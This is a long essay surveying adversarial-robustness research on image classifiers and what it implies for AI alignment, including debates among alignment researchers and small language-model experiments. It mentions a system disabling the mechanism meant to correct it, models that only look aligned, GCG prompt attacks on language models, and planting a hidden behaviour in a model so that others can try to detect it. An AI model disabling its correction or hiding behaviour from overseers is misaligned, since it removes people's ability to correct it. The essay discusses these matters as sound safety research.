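Security has never been the only reason to study defences against adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues including Goodfellow, Mądry and Tsipras, gives three common reasons. Two of these are to stop real attackers and to find out how badly a system can fail when nobody is attacking it. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, but a deliberate search might find it. If even a strong attacker cannot make the system fail, random events are unlikely to do so.

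The remaining reason to study adversarial robustness is to measure progress towards human abilities. Networks classify many photographs about as accurately as people do, so robustness measures a difference between them that clean accuracy misses.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attacks are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well. Their defence is that a network that cannot resist these attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. The reasoning is simple if the realistic attacker's set of permitted changes, S, contains the norm ball B:

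$$\max_{\delta\in B} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

A pirate trying to get a boxing match past a filter can crop the video or add faint noise to it. Robustness to small perturbations inside the norm ball is therefore necessary for security against this attacker, but it isn't sufficient, because a filter that resists the noise may still fail against cropping.

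Robustness within a norm ball is not necessary against every attacker. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign cannot set each pixel in a car's camera image, so they cannot make every change in the norm ball. A network could be vulnerable to some of those changes and still be safe from stickers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that research on adversarial examples usually assumes an attacker who controls the pixels directly.

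They also want even researchers with no interest in security to state a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can design an experiment that would disprove a claim of robustness. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may show that a defence has little practical use, but it does not disprove a claim of robustness within those limits.

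More recently, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to norm-bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. They still prefer it, as a scientific problem, to much of the newer research on attacking and defending language models. With an image classifier, researchers can define success as a wrong label, set a fixed limit on changes to the image and use gradients to find strong attacks. With a language model, they have no agreed definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on the prompt, and people still find better attacks than automatic searches do.

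Rando and colleagues accept both finding real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding as reasons to research attacks, and they ask researchers to state which applies to their work. For scientific understanding, they recommend precise problems like the norm ball, because researchers who cannot solve those are unlikely to solve vaguer ones. The paper also presents the opposing view that the newer problems look harder only because researchers have stopped simplifying and started to study real threats.

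This defence of norm-bounded research is that the norm ball gives researchers a problem on which they can compare methods and detect false claims. It does not depend on readable gradients or transfer, and it would apply equally well if robust networks had no human-like features.

### The security record

Robust networks have become much more accurate under attack, which is what they were trained for. On CIFAR-10, the best model in Bunzel's comparison beats the 2017 network from Mądry's group by almost 30 percentage points, even though it faced a stronger attack with the same limit on changes to the image. But when an attacker can make only faint changes, the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and 38% of ImageNet images, including those they get wrong without an attack.

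Typical models do much worse than the best ones. Average robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 53.4% for CIFAR-10, 46.7% for ImageNet and 32.1% for CIFAR-100. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary architecture, only two had higher clean accuracy than their match, each by about 0.4 points.

The gap to perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 is slightly misleading, because people would also misclassify some of the altered images. Bartoldson's group estimates that the best network is about 15 points behind people. That is considerable progress, but the gap is still large for a problem that researchers chose because it was simple.

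Adversarial training has also lasted longer than most other defences. Gilmer and colleagues note that by 2018 three papers had shown a total of 18 defences to be less robust than their inventors had reported. The network that Mądry's group trained on MNIST had withstood many attacks within its L∞ budget of 0.3.

The same MNIST network got every digit wrong when Gilmer's group ignored the budget and let an attack freely change any pixel more than a distance of two from a bright one. A person could still read the digits. An even simpler attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random position and angle. Half the time it succeeded within six attempts. Neither attack contradicted the original claim, which covered only small changes. But an attacker who wanted to get a readable digit past the network would have no reason to keep the changes small.

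Robustness carries over better from one norm to another, though how much depends on the norms. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ganz's group, the ResNet trained against L∞ attacks resisted L2 attacks almost as well as the one trained against L2 attacks. The L2-trained ResNet did much worse against L∞ attacks, partly because those attacks can make larger changes. Their L2 size can be up to 1.74, more than three times the limit of the L2 attack.

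*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing with several norms reveals failures that a ranking based on one norm does not show. The study tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with L∞ robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, against attacks with L∞, L2 and L1 budgets. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Not every failure in such a test is a fault, because a large enough change can turn an image of one class into an image of another. Tsipras and colleagues did this with less than half of the study's largest L∞ change, which was 0.3.

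Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling natural changes. The network becomes more resistant to disturbances in fine and medium detail but less resistant to those that affect an image more broadly. In one comparison, accuracy on foggy images was 85.7% with ordinary training and 55.3% with adversarial training. Some critics conclude that robust networks have swapped one set of superficial patterns for another, and that researchers should test many kinds of change instead of focusing on small gradient-based ones. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that a network should withstand far more than norm-bounded changes, but said their work was about alignment with human perception.

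### What a side benefit can show

Better features could justify the work on adversarial training even if it made no classifier secure against attackers. Similarly, a drug developed for heart disease that does little for the heart but relieves migraine may have been well worth the research, but people with heart disease still need another treatment.

Robust training can also have harmful side effects. For example, it makes it easier to find out whose data a network was trained on, which is a security problem.

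The benefits would be stronger evidence about the security work if they depended on its success. In that case, networks should become more human-like as they become more robust, but the evidence for this is mixed. The clearest improvement comes from a little robustness. Readable gradients appear at an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the best budget for transfer is often far too small for a useful defence. In Gaziv's experiment, changes made with a network trained at a budget of 3 steered people better than those made with a network trained at a budget of 10. Among Feather's 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognizable metamers.

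Other measures keep improving. In tests by Shah and colleagues, large gradient values became a better guide to useful pixels as the perturbation budget grew. In the study by Salvatore and colleagues, the set of images that a network confidently assigned to one class kept shrinking as robust accuracy rose. The first result is harder to dismiss than the second, which depends partly on how the researchers sampled the images.

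Part of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "more robust". A larger perturbation budget in training forces a network to ignore bigger changes, which eventually include differences between real objects, and this can damage useful features. A better architecture or more data can raise robust accuracy at the same budget without forcing the network to ignore anything more, so it may not do the same damage.

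*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 21 robust ImageNet classifiers and concluded that high robust accuracy does not guarantee that a network categorizes images as people do. Of these classifiers, 17 were among the 24 highest-ranked L∞ models on RobustBench, which ranks them all at the same perturbation budget. Nanda's results support this conclusion, since a robust VGG16 and a robust ResNet-18 had similar robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but differed greatly in how recognizable their reconstructed images were.

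This matters for the third motive that Carlini and colleagues describe, measuring progress towards human abilities, because human-like features are then part of the aim rather than a side benefit. Norm-bounded robustness is somewhat useful here, since it distinguishes robust networks from ordinary ones on almost every test with human observers. It is a much poorer guide to which of two robust networks is more human-like.

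Methods that take less computation provide some of the same benefits. Gradient penalties and random noise can make gradients readable, and blurring the training images improves transfer to CIFAR. Most of these networks are also somewhat robust, so robustness may still contribute. But the benefits seldom require the thorough search for the worst perturbation that a defence needs. In the transfer experiments of Utrera and colleagues, training with one PGD step worked nearly as well as training with twenty.

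We can't know whether researchers would have found the benefits without an interest in security, but some of the ingredients came from elsewhere. Drucker and Le Cun proposed penalizing input gradients in 1992, long before the work on adversarial examples in deep networks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that Szegedy's original paper had no security motive either. People who wanted to visualize features were already trying to get recognizable images out of ordinary networks.

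The security motive led researchers to train against stronger attacks, which probably helped them discover that adversarial training can produce readable gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez used one-step attacks in 2017, and from their results they could reasonably have concluded that the method was not worth pursuing for this purpose. Mądry's group trained against a stronger search because they wanted a defence that would withstand a determined attacker, and Tsipras and colleagues then saw readable gradients clearly in networks trained that way. Later work showed that a weaker search can be enough with a suitable budget, but by then researchers knew what to look for.

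Competition to build better defences also gave researchers a shared benchmark and many trained networks. Researchers later used Salman's ImageNet networks in studies of sparsity and superposition. Interest in security therefore probably led to the discoveries some years earlier, though the older work on gradient penalties and feature visualization suggests that someone would eventually have made them anyway.

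### The best case for each verdict

The strongest argument for this work as security research is that it taught people how to test defences. Researchers learned to state exactly what an attacker may do, to design attacks for each new defence and to distrust a high score until others have tried to lower it. Adversarial training survived this scrutiny when many other defences did not. Many realistic attackers can make the changes within the norm ball, among others, so a system that faces them must eventually resist those changes. Adversarial training already offers real protection for the rare system whose attackers control the pixels and need their changes to be faint.

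None of this depends on gradients that people can read, so citing those gradients does not help defend the security work. Adversarially trained models still defend poorly against attacks outside the training budget.

The work is informative as research on representation learning, regardless of its relevance to security. Researchers can keep the architecture and data the same, change only the training objective, and observe the effect on the gradients, the reconstructed images and the answers people give when shown altered photographs. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also showed that networks can learn to classify photographs from patterns that people do not notice.

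The practical benefits support this case less strongly. Adversarially trained models transfer only slightly better on most full-resolution datasets, and newer generators make better images than robust classifiers do. Researchers have mainly gained knowledge about how training determines the features a network uses, along with a tool for changing them.

The evidence supports treating adversarial training as representation learning better than it supports treating it as security research. Gilmer and colleagues suggested in 2018 that researchers present this work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security, and later results have mostly proved them right. However good the features become, that judgement would be reversed only if norm-bounded training prevented more harm than its extra errors caused in a system in actual use, with attackers whose methods are known.

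## What alignment researchers infer from these results

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. Researchers who work on it worry about systems that choose actions by searching for whatever a learned function scores highly. An attack on an image classifier is a small, measurable example of such a search. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave argues that existing alignment proposals face serious problems because all current machine-learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack.

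Suppose a network has learned to predict how good people would consider a plan. Its score for a plan x is

$$\hat u(x) = u(x) + e(x)$$

where u is the judgement people would make and e is the network's error. The error may be tiny for almost every ordinary plan. But a system that picks the highest-scoring plan out of a vast number will favour plans with large positive errors as well as good ones. No outside attacker is necessary, because the system's own search can find the errors.

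*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), a LessWrong post, describes an experiment that shows how a nearly perfect classifier can fail this way. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and others trained a network to tell whether a point in high-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million random points. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, which has a separate radius along each axis. All of these radii should have been between 1 and 1.3, but most were not.

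A simple calculation shows how this can happen. An ellipsoid with radii r₁, r₂ and so on assigns a point to the inner sphere if

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i^2}{r_i^2} < 1$$

Suppose there are 500 dimensions, and the radius is 0.9 along half the axes and 1.5 along the rest, so every radius is wrong. A random point spreads its squared length almost evenly over the dimensions, so the errors mostly cancel. The sum is about 0.84 for points on the inner sphere and 1.42 for points on the outer one, and the classifier would misclassify fewer than one random point in a billion. But for an inner point exactly along a short axis, the sum is 1.23 and the classifier gets it wrong. Random tests would almost never find that point, while a search for errors would find it easily.

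### The 2018 disagreement

The alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether better training could remove such errors. Christiano had proposed training AI assistants on human approval, with each generation of assistants helping people supervise the next. In a 2018 comment on a summary of this plan, Yudkowsky named the difficulty of robust learning as one of his two critical disagreements.

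He accepted that gradient descent could produce human-level ability, but expected the learned function to have "weird squiggles" like those that adversarial examples expose. By this he meant inputs that seem typical of the training data but on which the system does not do what people intended. He predicted that, by the time people were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from machine learning, nobody would have a competitive form of supervised learning free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also thought that no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. He still wanted the research to succeed, and said he would recommend giving Goodfellow $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it productively.

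Christiano replied that a network probably has to be larger, and so needs more data, to classify every perturbation of a natural image correctly rather than just most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. He was more concerned about rare failures that do great harm, such as a system disabling the mechanism meant to correct it.

The two predictions are compatible. Christiano's covers perturbations of natural images and assumes as much capacity and data as necessary, while Yudkowsky's covers any input that a powerful search could find and requires the method to be competitive.

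Later benchmark results partly support Christiano, since larger networks and more data have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But these benchmarks test only faint changes to small photographs. Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, so they don't meet Yudkowsky's condition that the method be competitive. His prediction about timing has held so far, since companies are now trying to build AGI with networks that remain vulnerable to adversarial examples.

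### Davis's case for the hopeful side

Davis thinks the experiments with human observers favour Christiano's view. The argument starts from the fact that whether an image is an adversarial example depends on how it looks to people, so no program can check it. A classifier is robust here if any change to an image that alters its answer would also alter a person's. Attacking such a classifier means finding the smallest change in what the picture shows.

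Davis finds signs of human-like features in the MNIST network that Mądry's group trained. Attacks with a large enough L2 budget to succeed deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Davis's main evidence is the human-observer experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which changes that misled robust networks also changed people's answers. Davis tentatively concludes that adversarial examples are not a fundamental flaw in machine learning, and that better methods, which may need more computation, may remove the squiggles. Davis also warns against treating adversarial examples as "solved".

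In the experiment, Gaziv's group looked only for changes up to a fixed size. Nanda's group found mismatches with human perception even in robust networks when it searched for them directly, and the estimates by Salvatore and colleagues support this finding. Davis's evidence therefore shows that adversarial training removes many of the errors near photographs, but it provides little information about errors that a thorough search could find elsewhere.

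The post also considers an older worry in alignment, that designers might leave out one crucial human value and build a disastrous system. Current generative models make this seem less likely because they learn details that nobody specifies, as when image generators learn that faces have nostrils. Davis points out that a system could still learn all the right details for ordinary inputs and fail on the unusual ones that a search finds.

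A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains why generating a realistic face is easier than generating an example with an extremely high score. A face generator only has to produce another example like those in its training data, while finding an extremely high score requires a search. Suppose that random button presses beat the first boss in a video game once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A model trained on a million random attempts will have no wins in its training data, so it can't learn from them what a winning game looks like.

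### Objections to adversarial training as a solution

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, raised the main objections in the comments. The first is that adversarial training against one kind of perturbation might make a network rely less on particular features without correcting how it weighs conflicting evidence. Ordinary networks put more weight on fine detail than people do, and they give confident answers even when fine detail and overall shape indicate different classes.

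The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training is a narrow fix or changes a network's features more generally. Robust networks can do much worse than ordinary ones on foggy images, as one would expect from a narrow fix. But Engstrom's group could reconstruct recognizable images of objects from classes that the robust network had never trained on, so the change in its features was fairly general.

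Another commenter replied that the excessive weight on fine detail disappears in very large networks. ViT-22B, a vision transformer, reached a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people. It isn't clear how much of this came from size, since researchers may also have adjusted the training to improve the score. Another commenter noted that such networks still have adversarial examples, though these may look less strange to people.

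Wei Dai's other objections concern two requirements of adversarial training, a set of permitted changes and a correct label for every altered image. For small perturbations, researchers can limit the changes to a norm ball and keep the original photograph's label. A powerful system searching for the best plan may consider anything, so there is no obvious set to train on. Its best candidates may also be unlike any plan people have judged, so researchers can't copy a label from a nearby example.

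Asking people to judge the new plans would be slow and expensive, and a plan might exploit weaknesses in human judgement. Wei Dai cites Gaziv's experiment as a sign that people are not perfectly robust either. The experiment is weak evidence for this, but people can also misjudge a complicated plan for ordinary reasons.

Christiano's proposal is a partial answer. People would judge plans with help from AI assistants they already trusted, and separate teams would look for situations in which a new assistant might misbehave. This could produce better labels and a wider range of tests, but it depends on whether the assistants can accurately explain another system's reasoning, which the proposal's supporters treat as an open problem.

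Training can leave exploitable errors even when the labels are reliable. In Go, the rules determine who wins, and a program that trains by playing against itself faces an improving opponent that can make any legal move. One commenter asked whether this kind of training would avoid such errors, and another pointed out that KataGo, a strong Go program trained mainly this way, is still vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

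Wei Dai thinks researchers will have to go beyond adversarial training and work out how to extend human values correctly to unfamiliar situations, which may require first understanding how philosophical reasoning works. If this succeeded, it would address the objections, but it is much less ready to be tested by experiment than adversarial training is.

### Robustness as a tool for interpretability

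Adversarial training could help alignment by making networks easier to inspect, even if it doesn't remove every error. Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT when Filan (2023) interviewed him, argued in his blog series *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that the studies of interpretability and adversarial attacks are inseparable.

He pointed out that methods that improve a network's robustness, such as adversarial training, often improve its interpretability, and vice versa. An attack made of recognizable features can also show people what misleads a network. Interpretability tools can help researchers design attacks, and when such an attack succeeds, it shows that the tool revealed something real about the network.

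Casper's most important example for alignment is a network with a harmful behaviour that almost never appears during training. Ordinary testing would miss it because the inputs that trigger it are rare. But the network must contain a mechanism that produces it, so researchers might find the behaviour by examining or perturbing the internal activations directly.

Casper is less optimistic about understanding ordinary networks. After reviewing the debate over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features, he concluded that they are mostly features, largely because of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. He also cites Tsilivis and Kempe, who use an approximation for very wide networks. Useful features that people can't interpret appear in this approximation too, even though it depends on the dataset and not on any particular trained network. He considers this only weak evidence,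 since real networks might not use those features.

Casper doubts that superposition, in which features share directions, is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. He argues that if it were, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones of the same size, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. A reader questioned whether narrower layers necessarily mean more superposition, and later experiments by Gorton and Lewis give the superposition explanation more support than it had when Casper wrote.

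If ordinary networks rely on useful patterns that people can't recognize, then some of what they do can't be explained intuitively. Casper therefore recommends more work on building networks that are robust and interpretable from the start, though these would probably be somewhat less accurate on unperturbed images.

The image experiments support only part of this programme. Casper notes that Engstrom's group made features easier to visualize but did not use them for an engineering task. Finding a harmful behaviour that someone has hidden in a network requires much more than easier visualization. Readable gradients can also mislead, since participants in Bhusal and colleagues' study trusted the robust networks' maps more even where tests found little or no improvement in faithfulness.

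### Image classifiers as a small version of alignment

In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, Fort (2024) calls adversarial images a "baby version" of general AI alignment. In both cases, people want a machine to reproduce a function that they can apply but can't write down, such as recognizing a dog or judging whether an action is good. The machine agrees with people on nearly all ordinary inputs, but a small change to almost any of those inputs can make it fail. A fixed set of test questions will miss these failures, so researchers have to search for them. Fort considers adversarial training too inefficient to be a full solution and presents the defence he built with Lakshminarayanan as an alternative.

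The later failure of that defence illustrates the analogy better than its original results did. Zhang's group broke it even though attacks on it produced recognizable pictures, so such pictures don't prove that a model is robust. Researchers could make the same mistake, with much worse consequences, if they took readable internals as proof that a more powerful system was aligned.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence that had recently appeared at a leading computer security conference. Willison (2024) quotes his warning that it is relatively easy to make a model look aligned. Carlini said that researchers on adversarial images had a precise objective and still struggled to find effective defences after writing more than 9,000 papers.

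Alignment is harder than image classification in that a model's answers may be difficult to judge. Anyone can look at an altered photograph and tell whether the classifier is wrong, but there may be no such quick check for a long scientific argument or a plan whose effects appear years later. Progress on images would therefore be encouraging but would not solve this problem.

### Whether the effect carries over to language models

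Most alignment researchers now work with language models, and the image results may not apply directly to these models. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. A token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, and a small change to an embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real text. Adding a single word, such as "not", can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Training a model to ignore small changes may therefore match human judgement less well in language than in vision.

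Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, tested the connection from the other direction by training language models to have informative gradients, as Ganz's group had done with image models, and then measuring their robustness.

Their first experiment used a classifier built on the internal activations of DistilBERT, a small language model. It sorted product reviews into twelve classes, one for each combination of four languages and three ratings. The researchers rewarded gradients that pointed from one review's activations towards those of a random review in the target class. Under the strongest one-step attack they report, this raised accuracy from 8.9% to 25.7%. Training the gradient to reproduce the input lowered accuracy slightly, to 8.0%. The direction of the gradient evidently mattered, but pointing it towards other examples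 could also have made the classifier smoother, which is the same difficulty as in the image experiments. The attacks were designed for continuous inputs, so they presumably altered activations rather than words.

The main experiment trained small models with three hidden layers to write simple children's stories. The models had to predict the next token as usual, and also to recover tokens of the prompt from the gradient:

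$$L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{recovered prompt}}$$

In the "direction" variants, the researchers subtracted the gradient from the token's embedding and used the result to predict the token. In the "value" variants, they used the gradient alone. They also varied which tokens the model had to recover.

To test robustness, the researchers used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that uses gradients to find a nonsensical prompt that leads to a chosen continuation. In the table, recovery is the share of distinct prompt tokens that they could reconstruct. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

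| Tokens recovered in training | Recovery | GCG success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 20.9% | 95.9% | 4.83 |
| All, direction | 22.5% | 82.8% | 5.08 |
| First, direction | 13.3% | 89.3% | 6.82 |
| Masked, direction | 0.1% | 85.5% | 5.42 |
| All, value | 0.7% | 88.1% | 5.07 |
| First, value | 11.3% | 85.0% | 8.41 |
| Masked, value | 2.9% | 0.8% | 5.79 |

Every variant resisted the attack better than the ordinary model, but only one improved recovery of the prompt, and by less than two percentage points. The improvement in robustness therefore doesn't seem to come from more informative gradients. The most resistant model had one of the lowest recovery rates, which suggests that its gradient may have been useless to the attack. Gabrielli and colleagues trained this model again and got the same result, but they say it needs further investigation. An attack that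 didn't use gradients would be a good check.

These experiments are small, and they don't test whether the central image result holds for language. Testing that would require adversarially training a language model and checking whether its internals became easier to interpret. Casper's conclusions about unreadable features also apply mainly to vision. For a direct test, researchers could adversarially train one of two copies of a language model and plant the same hidden behaviour in both. Other researchers, who didn't know what the behaviour was, would then try to find it. If they succeeded more often with the adversarially trained copy, alignment researchers would have a practical reason to use adversarial training, even if it didn't stop every attack.
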